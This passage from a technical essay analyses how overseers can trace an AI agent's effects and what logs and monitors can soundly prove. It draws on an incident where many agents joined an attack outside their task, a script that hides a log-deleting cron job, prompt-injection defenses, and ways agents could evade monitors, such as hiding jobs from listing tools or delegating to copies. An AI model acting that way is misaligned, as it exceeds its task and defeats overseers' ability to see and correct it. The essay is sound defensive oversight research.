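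For most of the 700 agents, the investigation establishes participation but not causation. An agent that tried something and found nothing may not be part of any cause. We also can't calculate degrees of responsibility, because nobody knows how many agents the attack needed. If the agents had been interchangeable and any 10 had been enough, each would have a degree of 1/691. But if the attack had depended on one agent's discovery, that agent would have a degree of 1. Neither case would justify dividing the blame equally among the 700.

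OpenAI's own contribution is easier to assess. The attack would not have happened without its decision to launch these agents, so κ for OpenAI is close to 1 however many agents took part. Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack is more debatable. A few days earlier, heavy agent activity had crashed the same software store. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and fixed a vulnerability that had given agents administrator access, then switched to a fresh copy of the store and restarted the experiments on July 7.

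### When another agent chooses

In law, a later act by someone else can break the causal chain between an action and a harm. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré held that we do not trace the cause of an event back through a fully voluntary act. Feinberg named this the voluntary intervention principle and criticized it. Under this principle, the first agent's report in the running example did not cause the code edit in E6, because the second agent chose to make it. The Halpern-Pearl definition makes no exception for choices. If the second agent would not have edited the code without the report, writing the report was a cause of the edit.

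The principle is attractive because it places responsibility on whoever made the last decision and keeps an action's footprint from including everything others do in response. But even its sympathizers tend to allow exceptions. The philosopher Blomberg notes that Marya Schechtman, after saying that people can be held responsible only for their own actions, immediately adds that they may be responsible for someone else's action if they brought it about.

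The Hugging Face incident is a good reason not to apply the principle to agents' footprints. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received assignments that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Each of them could have refused. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers. If every such choice broke the causal chain, the coordinators would have caused almost nothing, and that conclusion would badly mislead an overseer deciding which agents to stop first.

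It is also doubtful that these choices were fully voluntary in the legal sense. METR notes that the agents may have taken one another's requests as instructions, and one researcher suggested that training to collaborate could explain their behavior. Text in a model's context can influence it in ways that have no close human parallel. It is probably best to keep the later event in the first agent's footprint, record that another agent's decision came in between, and consider that decision when assigning blame.

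### Whether the choice of model decides the answer

The main objection to the Halpern-Pearl approach is that the verdict depends on which variables are in the model. If we drop JD and ND from the model of the deleted logs, it reduces to D = J or N. The call and the nightly clean-up then play the same role in it, so the 2015 definition counts the two together as the cause, even though only the job deleted anything.

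In another example from Halpern, lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. With one variable for each and one for the fire, the cause is again the lightning and the match together. But if we add a variable for "the match was dropped and there was no lightning," and say that the fire occurs if there is lightning or this variable is 1, then lightning alone is the cause. Someone could choose variables in the same way to clear an agent.

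Halpern considers this a feature because a model expresses what we care about. In his view, using a model that singles out lightning is a way of asking whether the fire was due to lightning. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to understand a fire, but it is less reassuring when the company whose agent did the damage builds the model.

Another reply is to restrict the alternatives we may consider. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations" and adds assumptions about what normally happens. Suppose a script downloads a library from one server, though a second would have worked as well. If the model has a variable for each download, we can hold the second download fixed at "didn't happen," which makes choosing the first server a cause of having the library. A rule about normality excludes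 this scenario, because the second server would normally have worked if the script had chosen it.

But the rule can exclude too much. To conclude that the call deleted the logs, an overseer has to imagine a scheduled clean-up that runs but doesn't delete them, which isn't normal either. Chockler and Halpern raise the same doubt about a case in which Billy, who never misses, throws and misses. An overseer who applied the rule strictly could conclude that the call didn't delete the logs.

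Chockler and Halpern remark that the equations for a problem are typically obvious, while the choice of variables may not be. For agents on a computer, the variables are often easier to identify than the equations. A kernel trace can show which process deleted the logs, so a model should include that process. But nobody can write down the equation that determines what a second agent will do after reading a report. Running that agent repeatedly with and without the report would give two probabilities, but the definition requires a definite answer about what would have happened.

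## Where the footprint ends when effects are delayed or relayed

Under most of the definitions examined so far, the report, the download, the background process and the new job (E1 to E4) are effects of `run_tests.sh`. The definitions differ mainly on what happens after the call returns. The scheduler deletes the old logs an hour later (E5), and the next day a second agent edits code after reading the report (E6).

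The table applies each definition to the example under four assumptions: the record is accurate for whatever the definition covers, any monitor allowed the new job, cron and the second agent run outside the monitor's boundary, and nothing else was about to delete the logs.

| Definition | E1 to E4 | E5: deletion | E6: second agent's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with inaction when the call returns | All four | No. The logs still exist with or without the call. | No. The edit hasn't happened yet. |
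| Comparison with inaction after a two-day rollout | All four | Yes. The logs are gone only in the branch with the call. | Only if the second agent would have edited differently without the report. |
| Process tree | All four | No. Cron started the job. | No. The second agent has its own process tree. |
| Forward provenance search | All four | Yes. A chain of edges runs through the job file and cron. | Yes. The agent read the report before editing. |
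| Labels on files | All four | Yes. The job file passes the label to cron. | As a link. The second agent's own request started a new label. |
| Checkpoint around the agent | E1, E2 and E4. The background process stays inside the boundary. | No. The monitor released the job file, and cron acts outside. | No. The second agent is outside too. |
| Comparison limited to the workspace | E1, and E2 if package files land there. Cron's files lie elsewhere. | No. The comparison ended an hour earlier. | No. The comparison ended the day before. |
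| Effects that nobody authorized | E4. The developer's request leaves E2 and E3 debatable. | Yes. The developer authorized neither the job nor the deletion. | Depends on the second agent's instructions. |
| Actual causation | All four | Yes. The logs would have survived without the call. | Only if the second agent would not have made the edit without the report. |

The comparison with inaction appears twice in the table, with different answers, because its definition doesn't specify when to make the comparison. Much of the disagreement in the table comes from different rules about when to stop counting effects, not from different ideas of what an effect is.

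### Rules for when to stop

A time limit can be too long as well as too short. In the previous section's nightly clean-up example, comparing the two branches in the evening shows the deletion, but comparing them the next morning doesn't. Comparing them at several times, and counting a difference that appears at any of them, avoids this problem.

Ending the footprint at the edge of the process tree makes it depend on how somebody wrote the script. Suppose the script had instead started a background process that waited an hour and then deleted the logs. The process tree would have included the deletion, even though the same files would have disappeared at the same time. Process membership is easy to record, but falling outside the tree is a poor reason to leave an event out.

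AgentLoupe's labels stop at an explicit hand-off, when an agent receives a new request. This is a better rule, because a new request often means that someone else is now directing the work. But it covers only the hand-offs that its designers thought to list. Takashita's *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) is a study of how to contain systems whose connections change. Takashita inventoried one coding agent from the inside and found six channels through which it could carry something past a reset of its context. None of the six was the network, so disconnecting the machine would have left them all open.

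A checkpoint stops at release to the outside, so whether E5 counts depends on where the operator draws the boundary.

Finally, we could stop counting effects once another party makes a choice, which would exclude E6. An agent could then shrink its footprint by leaving instructions for a copy of itself, much as an agent under an impact penalty can build a subagent to avoid the penalty.

### How long to watch

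An overseer who can't run a second copy of the machine may simply watch the real one for a while. Suppose a job runs once every T hours and the watch begins at a random moment. The wait until the next run is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T hours. A watch of w hours sees the job if the wait is shorter than w, so the probability is

min(1, w/T)

If a job runs once a day, the chance that it runs during a two-hour watch is 2/24, or about 8%. The chance is 50% for a 12-hour watch, and only a full day of watching makes it certain.

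Takashita derives the same formula for a network in which the links between two halves work during only one step of a repeating cycle. A defender watches for w steps in a row and blocks every link that appears. In simulations with a 14-step cycle, watching for 4 steps kept the halves apart 35% of the time, and watching for 7 steps kept them apart 55%. The formula predicts 29% and 50%, which is close enough for a limited number of trials.

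Dividing the same hours into separate watches works less well. Twelve two-hour watches at independent random times of day add up to 24 hours, but the probability that they include a daily job is 1 − (11/12)¹², or about 65%, because some may cover the same times of day. Including every job is also harder than including one. If 24 daily jobs run an hour apart, a 23-hour watch misses one.

The formula assumes that the start of the watch is independent of the schedule. A watch that begins when the call returns breaks this assumption, because the call set the schedule. Takashita notes that if an adversary can choose the time after the watch has ended, the probability is 0 for any watch shorter than the full period.

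It is therefore better to read the new job file, which contains the schedule, and watch until the job has run. Even one run may not be enough, because a job that deletes logs older than 30 days, for example, may delete nothing the first time.

### When the path runs through a model

E6 is harder to judge than E5. Suppose the second agent read the report, ten source files and a request from its user before it edited the code. In an ordinary program, taint tracking could follow the report's data from one instruction to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for language models because they may summarize or rewrite a text, or use it only to choose the next tool. The edit could depend on the report without containing a word of it. Once an item is in a model's context, any later call might depend on it.

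An overseer can count every later call as dependent, rerun the agent without the item, or limit in advance what passes through the model.

### Counting every later call

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cautiously treats everything a model writes after reading untrusted content as tainted until some outside procedure clears it, because no general method can determine whether the content made a difference. If we treat the report this way, E6 is an effect of the first agent's call, and so is everything else the second agent writes in that session, including edits unrelated to the tests.

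*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) applies similar reasoning to calls that a monitor refused. In the main example, hidden instructions tell an agent to read `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps hashed passwords. The monitor refuses the call, and the agent then sends an email saying that the file exists. The refused call returned no data, so an ordinary provenance graph has no edge from it to the email, even though the agent learned about the file from the refusal. Chinaei's monitor, ARM, adds a node for each refused call and an edge from that node to the next call. ARM blocks any call reachable through such an edge.

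Any later call might reflect what the agent learned, but ARM directly links only the next one. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM can miss an agent that waits before using the information, and that it can block a harmless call that merely came next.

ARM blocked all three attacks in Chinaei's test and made each decision in less than a millisecond. A simpler monitor, which checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, blocked none. However, Chinaei designed each attack so that catching it required a feature the simpler monitor lacked. The test also didn't measure how often ARM blocks harmless calls, which is likely to be the main drawback of such a rule.

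### Rerunning without the item

A rerun can test whether the item made a difference. The cheapest kind examines one decision. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, score each item X in the context C by how much it raises the log-probability of the agent's proposed call, Y:

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

If the second agent would make its edit with probability 0.8 when it has the report and 0.2 when it doesn't, the report's score is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. CausalArmor divides each score by the length of the call. If an untrusted item scores higher than the user's request, CausalArmor removes any instructions from that item and has the agent decide again.

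In a simulated shop where the attacker adapted to the conversation, CausalArmor reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The agent completed 71.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 73.6%, and took 1.38 times as long. CausalArmor uses a smaller model to compute its scores because companies often don't reveal their models' probabilities. The scores work well for stopping attacks, but they are weaker evidence about why the agent acted, because they describe how the smaller model responds to the context.

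*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) also changes the context at one decision and compares only the next action, because full reruns take a lot of compute and may diverge for unrelated reasons. But an item in the context can matter because of what it leads the agent to do later. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted documents one at a time from a search agent's context and reran the rest of each search. In one search, the agent had to find which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. A passage that named the governor but no party was essential, because the agent needed the name for its next query.

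Across 23,322 document deletions, the median effect was zero on the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. This is good evidence that counting everything in the context as a cause includes far too much. About 37% of the deletions left the agent worse off on a combined score. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues emphasize that nearly all the documents removed in those harmful deletions looked useless to a model that read them in isolation. But only 3.3% of all the documents helped that model, so almost any document would have looked useless. The answers were also slightly better on average after a deletion, which suggests that some of the differences came from disturbing the run rather than from losing the document.

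Repeated runs and a placebo can help separate these explanations. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step and left the agent's original action unchanged, 27.7% of the attempts succeeded.

Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that redrawing one step also redraws every later step, so an early step that made no difference can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new draw still clearly changes the outcome. Another problem is that when two steps cause a failure only together, testing each one separately can credit both with the whole failure. The same could happen if the second agent edited the code only because it had both the report and its user's request. To address this, Shah averages each step's contribution over different combinations of the others. In a constructed case with two equally responsible steps, those steps scored 0.44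 and 0.45, and a third scored almost nothing. Shah tested the method only on constructed cases, and it doesn't cover real tools with side effects.

The most relevant method for E6 may be C3, which *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes in a survey. C3 fixes the history up to one agent's message, substitutes other messages and compares how well the group of agents does afterward. An investigator could substitute a different report in the same way. However, the number of reruns grows with the number of items. Testing 50 items with five full reruns each takes 250 reruns, plus the placebos.

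### Passing only checked values

Restricting what the acting agent reads avoids many of these reruns. In a design from *L3M* (2026), a separate agent with no other access reads an untrusted page and answers a fixed question with one of three words. Only that word reaches the acting agent. The page can therefore convey at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits per question, provided the call's timing and failures reveal nothing more.

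Other designs let a little more through. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives a scheduling agent a list of proposed meeting times instead of the email thread. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) permits dates, numbers within set limits and choices from a list, but the user must approve any free text.

If the second agent received only the number of failed tests, the report couldn't give it hidden instructions. But the edit might still depend on the report, because that number could determine whether the agent edits anything. Passing only checked values limits what an item can make an agent do, but it doesn't show that the item had no effect. It also withholds details that a coding agent needs, such as error messages. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that designs which fix a plan before reading anything untrusted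 are less suitable for software engineering, where agents have to keep reading results and revising their plans.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model read everything but checks the values in its calls. Before each call, the system compares every argument with values saved from earlier results, and a match links the earlier result to the new call. The system then looks for unsafe paths through these links. Separately, it checks whether the user's request authorizes the call's effects.

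The matching finds exact copies and a fixed set of re-encodings, but not paraphrases, translations or values split into pieces. If the second agent reads in the report that a date function fails in leap years and writes its own fix, PACE does not link the report to the edit.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. On AgentDojo, the success rate of the most effective group of attacks fell from 48.0% to 0%, 99.8% to 5.1% and 100% to 8.1%. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by less than three percentage points on every full benchmark. They also tested PACE's parts separately, using one model and fewer cases. The table gives the results for AgentDojo and for PASB, which tests attacks on a personal assistant.

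| Checks in use | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed | PASB: successful attacks | PASB: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 41.4% | 100% |
| Paths only | 0% | 13.6% | 31.0% | 0% |
| Authorization only | 0% | 64.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 100% |

The path check alone prevented most of the useful work, and on PASB it still let many attacks through. Most of the protection came from the authorization check, which can reject a call without establishing what influenced it. The full system can also restore a call that the path check blocked if the authorization check approves it, so the proved guarantee about paths doesn't always apply to the version in these tests. The results are good evidence for checking effects against permissions, but weak evidence that anyone can follow influence through a model. On a third benchmark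 in the smaller test, the full system cut the share of tasks completed from 66.7% to 33.3%.

### Facts and purposes

Some of the disagreements in the first table are about facts, so the answers don't depend on why someone is asking. These include whether cron ran the clean-up because of the new job file, whether the logs would have survived the day without the call, and whether the second agent would have made the same edit without the report. The best available answer to the last question may be a probability. A process tree that omits E5 is incomplete as a list of what the call caused.

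Once the facts are known, which events to list depends on the purpose. Someone repairing the machine needs to know about E5. If the report was wrong, they also need to know about E6, even though another agent chose to make the edit. For repairs, an overlong list does little harm as long as someone checks each item before undoing it.

For prevention, the list can stop at E4, because refusing the new job also prevents the deletion.

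Assigning blame requires knowing both what the call caused and what each agent had permission to do. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, found that a measure of influence can be a poor guide to permission. In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number. The researchers built 24 such cases and moved one necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result, keeping the action and its authorization the same. On a score like CausalArmor's, the action looked more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than switching to an unauthorized action did. So even an exact measurement of how much the report influenced the edit in E6 would not show whether the second agent was allowed to make it.

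## What a monitor can soundly claim to have seen

An overseer who counts the deletion of the old logs (E5) as an effect of `run_tests.sh` still needs evidence of whether the deletion happened. The first agent's tool log doesn't provide that evidence, because its entries are the same whether or not the old logs were deleted.

A history H is everything that happened during some period, and r(H) is the record that H leaves. A claim is sound given a record ρ if it is true in every possible history H with r(H) = ρ.

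The idea comes from the logic of knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) developed it for networks of computers that exchange messages. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives each participant a local state containing all the information available to it. A participant knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation where the participant would have the same local state. For a monitor, the record serves as the local state.

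A claim can be true without being sound. For example, "The script added no scheduled job" may well be true, but a tool log isn't enough evidence to make the claim sound.

Soundness also depends on which histories we treat as possible. If an agent can edit its own log, a log entry for `run_tests.sh` is compatible with a history in which the script never ran. Protecting the log rules out that history, so a monitor that sees the entry can soundly claim that the script ran. An overseer who wrongly assumes that the log is protected will judge some false claims to be sound.

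### Two histories with the same record

In history A, the script runs the tests, writes the report and prints "tests passed." In history B, it also adds a scheduled job before printing the same words. The tool log contains the same call and output in both.

Any fixed rule for reading the log must return the same verdict for A and B. A job was added only in B, so either definite verdict would be wrong in one of the two cases, and "unknown" is the only answer that is never wrong. A more capable model can make a better guess from the same log, but it can't soundly claim that a job was or wasn't added. A kernel trace can support a sound claim because it contains the write to cron's job file in B but not in A.

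Chen and colleagues apply this argument to defenses that decide whether to allow an agent's effect. Each defense receives only part of the execution history, which they call a projection. If a history that breaks the rules and one that follows them have the same projection, the defense can't reliably distinguish them. In their outage example, the agent could have written the same message from public notes instead of the log with the secret key, so a filter that checks only the message has to treat the two cases alike.

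Chen and colleagues use this to argue that a defense needs a record of the whole task, which Cordon keeps. But the argument also applies to Cordon, which can't distinguish two histories that have the same recorded dependencies and differ only in how the model used a result.

### What each kind of claim requires

To claim that an action happened, a monitor needs an authentic log entry for it. If a trustworthy writer recorded a deletion and nobody forged the entry, the deletion happened, even if the record lacks much else. A more detailed claim needs a more detailed entry. *Auditable Agents* therefore measures separately how many relevant actions appear in a log and whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action.

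A monitor can soundly claim that nothing else happened only if it has a complete record of the relevant kind of event. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a version of this for audits. Suppose an operator claims that every action of its agent followed a policy, but the agent could have taken one more action, against the policy, without changing any record that the operator doesn't control. The operator could leave that action out of its own log. The auditor would then have the same records whether the claim was true or false, so no sound rule could confirm it.

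Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The policy requires an approved permission, called a grant, for each external email with an attachment. The agent keeps a log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway records deliveries. Three emails lead to different problems:

- The gateway recorded the delivery of one email, and the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window. The server's log is complete for the period and contains no grant, so this email disproves the firm's claim.
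- The agent's log names no grant for another email, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. The grant may have existed, so the verdict is "undecidable."
- The agent's signed log contains three emails, but the gateway shows a fourth from the same account. The firm can't tell whether the agent or a person sent it, because they share the account.

One violation disproves the claim, but confirming it requires evidence about every email. Disproving a claim can also require a complete record. The chat-confirmed email counts as a violation only because the server's log records every grant and contains none for that email.

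Even a complete record of what happened doesn't by itself justify the claim "this call caused it", because the claim is partly about what would have happened without the call. For E5, the justification can come from the rule that cron runs whatever is in its job file. If the trace shows that the script wrote the job, that cron ran it and that nothing else was going to delete the logs, the causal claim follows. No comparable rule connects the report to the second agent's edit (E6), so an overseer would have to rerun that agent without the report.

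A monitor cannot establish an agent's intent from effects alone. An agent that adds a job to hide its traces and an agent that adds the same job to save disk space can leave identical records. An agent's stated reason is evidence of its purpose, but the agent could write the same text whether or not that reason is true.

The table applies these requirements to five records of the running example. It assumes that each entry is authentic.

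| Record | "This happened" | "Nothing else happened" | "This call caused it" | "It was meant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool log | The agent submitted the call, and this text came back | No, because the log doesn't cover what the script did | Only for the returned text | Only the agent's stated reason, if it gave one |
| File comparison | These files changed between two times | Only that no other covered file was different at the end | No, since another program may have changed the files | No |
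| Kernel trace | This process wrote, deleted or connected | Only for the kinds of event it covers on this machine, if it lost none | Which process started another or wrote a file, but not whether reading a file mattered | No |
| Network proxy | This request left, with this content | No other request left, if the proxy is the only way out and lost no entries | Not without a record of which process sent the request | No |
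| Remote service's log | The service received this request from this account | No other request reached this service, if its log is complete | No, since several programs or people may use the account | No |

A monitor can sometimes soundly claim more by combining records. The proxy shows what the installer requested and the kernel trace shows which process opened the connection, so together they can link the request to the script. But even five records can't show that nobody added a cron job if none of them covers cron's job file.

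### What a monitor can enforce

If a monitor blocks every forbidden effect, and every such effect has to pass through it (complete mediation), it can soundly claim that none occurred. It doesn't need to record anything else. Finding out which rules a monitor can enforce can therefore let an overseer make more claims about what did not happen.

David and colleagues state a theorem about this in *Alignment Contracts*. It concerns monitors that can only allow or block each event and that base their decisions on what they observe. A rule divides finite sequences of events into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A monitor enforces the rule if it never lets an unacceptable sequence through and never blocks any part of an acceptable one. According to the theorem, a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when two conditions hold:

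- The rule is observable. If two sequences look the same to the monitor, the rule accepts both or rejects both.
- Every violation is complete after a finite number of events, and no later event can undo it.

David and colleagues assume both directions of this equivalence and leave them for whoever applies the theorem to prove. Their computer-checked proof shows only that the theorem follows if both directions hold.

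Every enforceable rule meets the two conditions. If two sequences look the same to the monitor, it makes the same decisions about both, so it can't pass one in full and block part of the other. Once it has blocked an event, nothing that happens later puts that event back into the sequence.

The other obligation is to show that the monitor enforces any rule that meets both conditions. Not every monitor does. A rule against POST requests meets both conditions, but a monitor that blocks everything doesn't enforce it, because the monitor also blocks acceptable requests. Someone has to build a monitor for the particular rule, such as one that allows an event only if the resulting sequence is still acceptable. This also requires a way to compute whether a sequence is acceptable.

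The theorem is useful mainly as a checklist. A rule against malicious intent fails the observability condition because a benign and a hostile model can produce the same events. A rule about the content of requests also fails it if the monitor doesn't receive that content.

The condition about finite violations goes back to *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), which studied monitors that stop a program just before it breaks a rule. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some specified bad thing never happens. "Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property, because each violation ends with a specific message that the monitor can stop. "Every request eventually gets an answer" isn't one, because however long a request has waited, the answer could still come.

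Schneider's result also means that a monitor can't exactly enforce a policy on information flow. Whether one value influences another depends partly on what would have happened in other runs, and a monitor observes only the current one. A monitor therefore can't enforce the rule that the report must not influence the second agent's edit. It can enforce a stricter rule, that an agent may not edit code after opening the report, but this also blocks edits that the report wouldn't have influenced.

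Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, add that a monitor may observe some events it can't prevent, such as the passage of time. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure, because it can block the login. It can't enforce a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three minutes, because it can't stop time from passing. If the deadline passes without a delivery, the monitor can soundly report a violation. Similarly, a monitor that can only block actions can't guarantee that a backup will follow every deletion within an hour, but one that can run the backup itself might be able to.

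### Whether a hidden event must show itself

A monitor that can't observe an event directly may still detect it from its consequences. Engineers call a system diagnosable if an observer can always eventually infer that a hidden fault occurred. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, illustrates this with four systems that emit a visible signal at each step. The signal is normal unless a hidden error occurs.

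| What the observer sees from the error onward | Can the observer eventually infer the error? | Within a fixed number of steps? |
|---|---|---|
| The normal signal twice, then an alarm forever | Yes | Yes |
| The normal signal forever | No | No |
| One blank step, then the normal signal forever | Yes | Yes |
| The normal signal for any finite time, then an alarm forever | Yes | No |

The observer can detect the error from the blank step only because it expects a signal at every step. If signals arrived at irregular times, a missing one would not prove that an error had occurred.

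Bollig counts the system with the unpredictable delay as diagnosable. Many engineers use a stricter definition, such as the one in *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023), which requires the fault to become apparent within a bounded number of events. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) states this kind of condition using pairs of runs. An observer can't always detect a fault within d steps if some run with the fault and some run without it still look the same d steps after the fault.

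The stricter definition is better suited to oversight because a bound lets an overseer draw a conclusion from not seeing an effect. Suppose a monitor can't see cron's job file but records every deletion in the log folder. If any job the script might add would delete a log within 24 hours, then after 24 hours without a deletion the monitor can soundly claim that the script added no job. If a job might instead wait until the disk is full, the monitor can't soundly claim this no matter how long it waits.

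The agent may choose the schedule, so the bound has to come from something the operator controls, such as a scheduler that refuses jobs set more than a day ahead.

### When "unknown" is the only sound answer

Bollig's monitor returns "true" if the property holds in every history compatible with its observations, "false" if it fails in all of them, and "?" otherwise. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) similarly uses a third truth value to represent gaps in the monitor's information, which late entries may fill.

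A deadline can make the third verdict unavoidable. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove this for monitors that combine reports from several machines. They consider an adversary who can delay or suppress reports but can't forge them. If detecting a violation takes events from at least two machines, no monitor can have all three of these properties:

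- It is sound, so it never gives a false all-clear or a false alarm.
- It is decisive, so it never answers "unknown."
- It is available, so it always answers by the deadline.

The earlier case of the server that fails at 10 simultaneous requests shows why. Suppose each agent reports its own requests to a monitor, and reports arrive from nine agents but not from the tenth. In one history, the tenth agent sent a request and the adversary blocked its report. In another, it sent nothing. The monitor has received the same nine reports by the deadline in both histories, so either definite answer would be wrong in one of them.

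The result does not apply if the monitor needs evidence from only one machine, has no deadline, or knows the longest time a report can take to arrive. In the last case, the absence of a report is informative once that time has passed.

Otherwise the monitor needs a way to tell whether its evidence is complete. Kekatos and colleagues have each machine number its events and regularly send the highest number so far, with the time. If the monitor has events 1, 2 and 4, event 3 is missing. If it has events 1 to 3 and the regular message gives 5, events 4 and 5 are missing. If the regular message doesn't arrive, the monitor marks that machine as unavailable.

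This takes only one extra message per machine in each period, however many events there are. Some such message is necessary, because the monitor can't soundly report that no violation occurred if a machine that could have contributed to one sends nothing. Kekatos and colleagues tested the system on a swarm of robots whose plans came from a language model. The system gave no false all-clears during the faults they introduced, while a simpler coordinator gave three.

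The numbering is reliable only if each machine correctly numbers everything it does. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that an independent witness is needed when a machine underreports its activity. If an agent's harness drops an event before numbering it, the remaining numbers have no gap.

### What a hash chain proves

Many proposals for trustworthy agent logs rely on a hash chain, which makes later changes detectable. Suppose a log has three entries: e₁ is the call to `run_tests.sh`, e₂ is the new scheduled job and e₃ is the output "tests passed." Each entry gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

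h₁ = H(h₀, e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

Here h₀ is a fixed starting value and H is a function for which it is practically impossible to find two inputs with the same output. If someone changes e₂, recomputing h₂ and h₃ no longer gives the recorded values. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also replace the hashes, so it helps if someone else keeps a copy of the last hash.

| What someone does to the log | Do the log's own hashes reveal it? | Does an outside copy of the last hash reveal it? |
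|---|---|---|
| Changes e₂ but leaves the hashes alone | Yes | Yes, after recomputing the hashes |
| Changes e₂ and recomputes h₂ and h₃ | No | Yes |
| Removes e₃ and h₃ | No | Yes |
| Never enters e₂ in the first place | No | No |

In the last row, the log has only two entries from the start, so the outside party receives the hash of that shorter log and the hashes match. A valid chain therefore shows that nobody altered the entries after the outside party received the hash, but not that the entries were true or that the log contained every event.

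Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a system of this kind, described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). Each log entry has fields for the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its observed effects, the sources the agent used, the versions of the code and any delegation from another agent. The recorder chains the entries and groups them into batches. It combines the hashes in each batch in pairs until one remains. It then computes a new hash from that one and the previous batch, and publishes the new hash on a public blockchain. Someone can later check a single entry against the published hash without the whole log.

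They altered logs of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected 90% of edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last entry, which has no later entry to expose them. The 90% figure reflects the choice of positions, because one of the ten was the last entry, the only unprotected one in 10,000. Adding the batches raised detection to 100%. Only publishing the hashes exposed a forked log, in which the operator keeps two internally consistent versions and shows them to different people.

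The protection adds about 48 microseconds to a typical event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events costs an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log won't include it. They also can't guarantee that entries written after an attacker takes over the machine are true. To make the gateway for tool calls harder to bypass, they suggest running it in protected hardware that can prove which code is running.

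Two other experiments confirm that a log with a valid hash chain can still be incomplete or false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made a harness omit or invent entries as it wrote its log, and the log's hash chain was valid in all 28 runs. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that approves or refuses tool calls. When the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk, crashes lost the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain was still valid.

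In Shaw's remedy, the service saves each decision before returning it. If it can't, it returns an error, and a strictly configured client then refuses the tool call. In 70 runs with crashes and other faults, the log contained every decision that reached a client, but also 287 that never did. An entry in such a log supports the claim that the service approved a call, but not that the call ran.

Dai and colleagues instead have the sandbox keep its own record of the messages between the harness and the model and of the processes that run. A checker compares this record with the harness's log. An event that appears only in the sandbox's record suggests that the log omits something, and one that appears only in the log suggests a fabricated entry. This comparison can expose omissions that no hash chain can, but only of events that the sandbox can record.

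### When the sensors look right

A second writer helps less if the agent can deceive both. Alignment researchers call an extreme version of this problem eliciting latent knowledge, which the Alignment Research Center posed in 2021. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. The footage looks the same whether the system protects the diamond or lets a thief take it and put a picture in front of the lens.

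A model that plans such actions has to predict their results, so its internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The aim is to train a second system, called a reporter, to extract this information and answer questions truthfully. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that describes the actual diamond gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading, and people can't label those cases correctly, so the training data fits both reporters.

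A coding agent could create a small version of this problem by replacing the program that lists scheduled jobs with one that leaves out the agent's own jobs. A monitor that relied on that program would then receive a list that looked normal.

If we could trust a reporter's account of the model's internal state, that state would be a valuable additional record. A monitor could use it to distinguish histories with identical files and network logs, including those that differ only in what the agent intended. But we would need evidence that the reporter is truthful in exactly the cases that people can't check, and good answers in other cases don't provide that evidence.

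### Claims with an error rate

If overseers accepted only sound claims, they would have to answer "unknown" to many important questions, including whether the report influenced the second agent's edit. They would still have to approve or refuse the next call. A probabilistic claim, such as "fewer than one in a thousand calls like this one add a hidden job," can help with that decision even though it doesn't rule out a hidden job in this call. The claim should come with an error rate and a description of the cases used to measure that rate.

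Suppose one call in 1,000 adds a hidden job, and a monitor misses 10% of these calls and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 calls, 10 add a hidden job. The monitor flags 9 of them, along with about 100 harmless calls, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. Of the roughly 9,900 calls it doesn't flag, one adds a hidden job.

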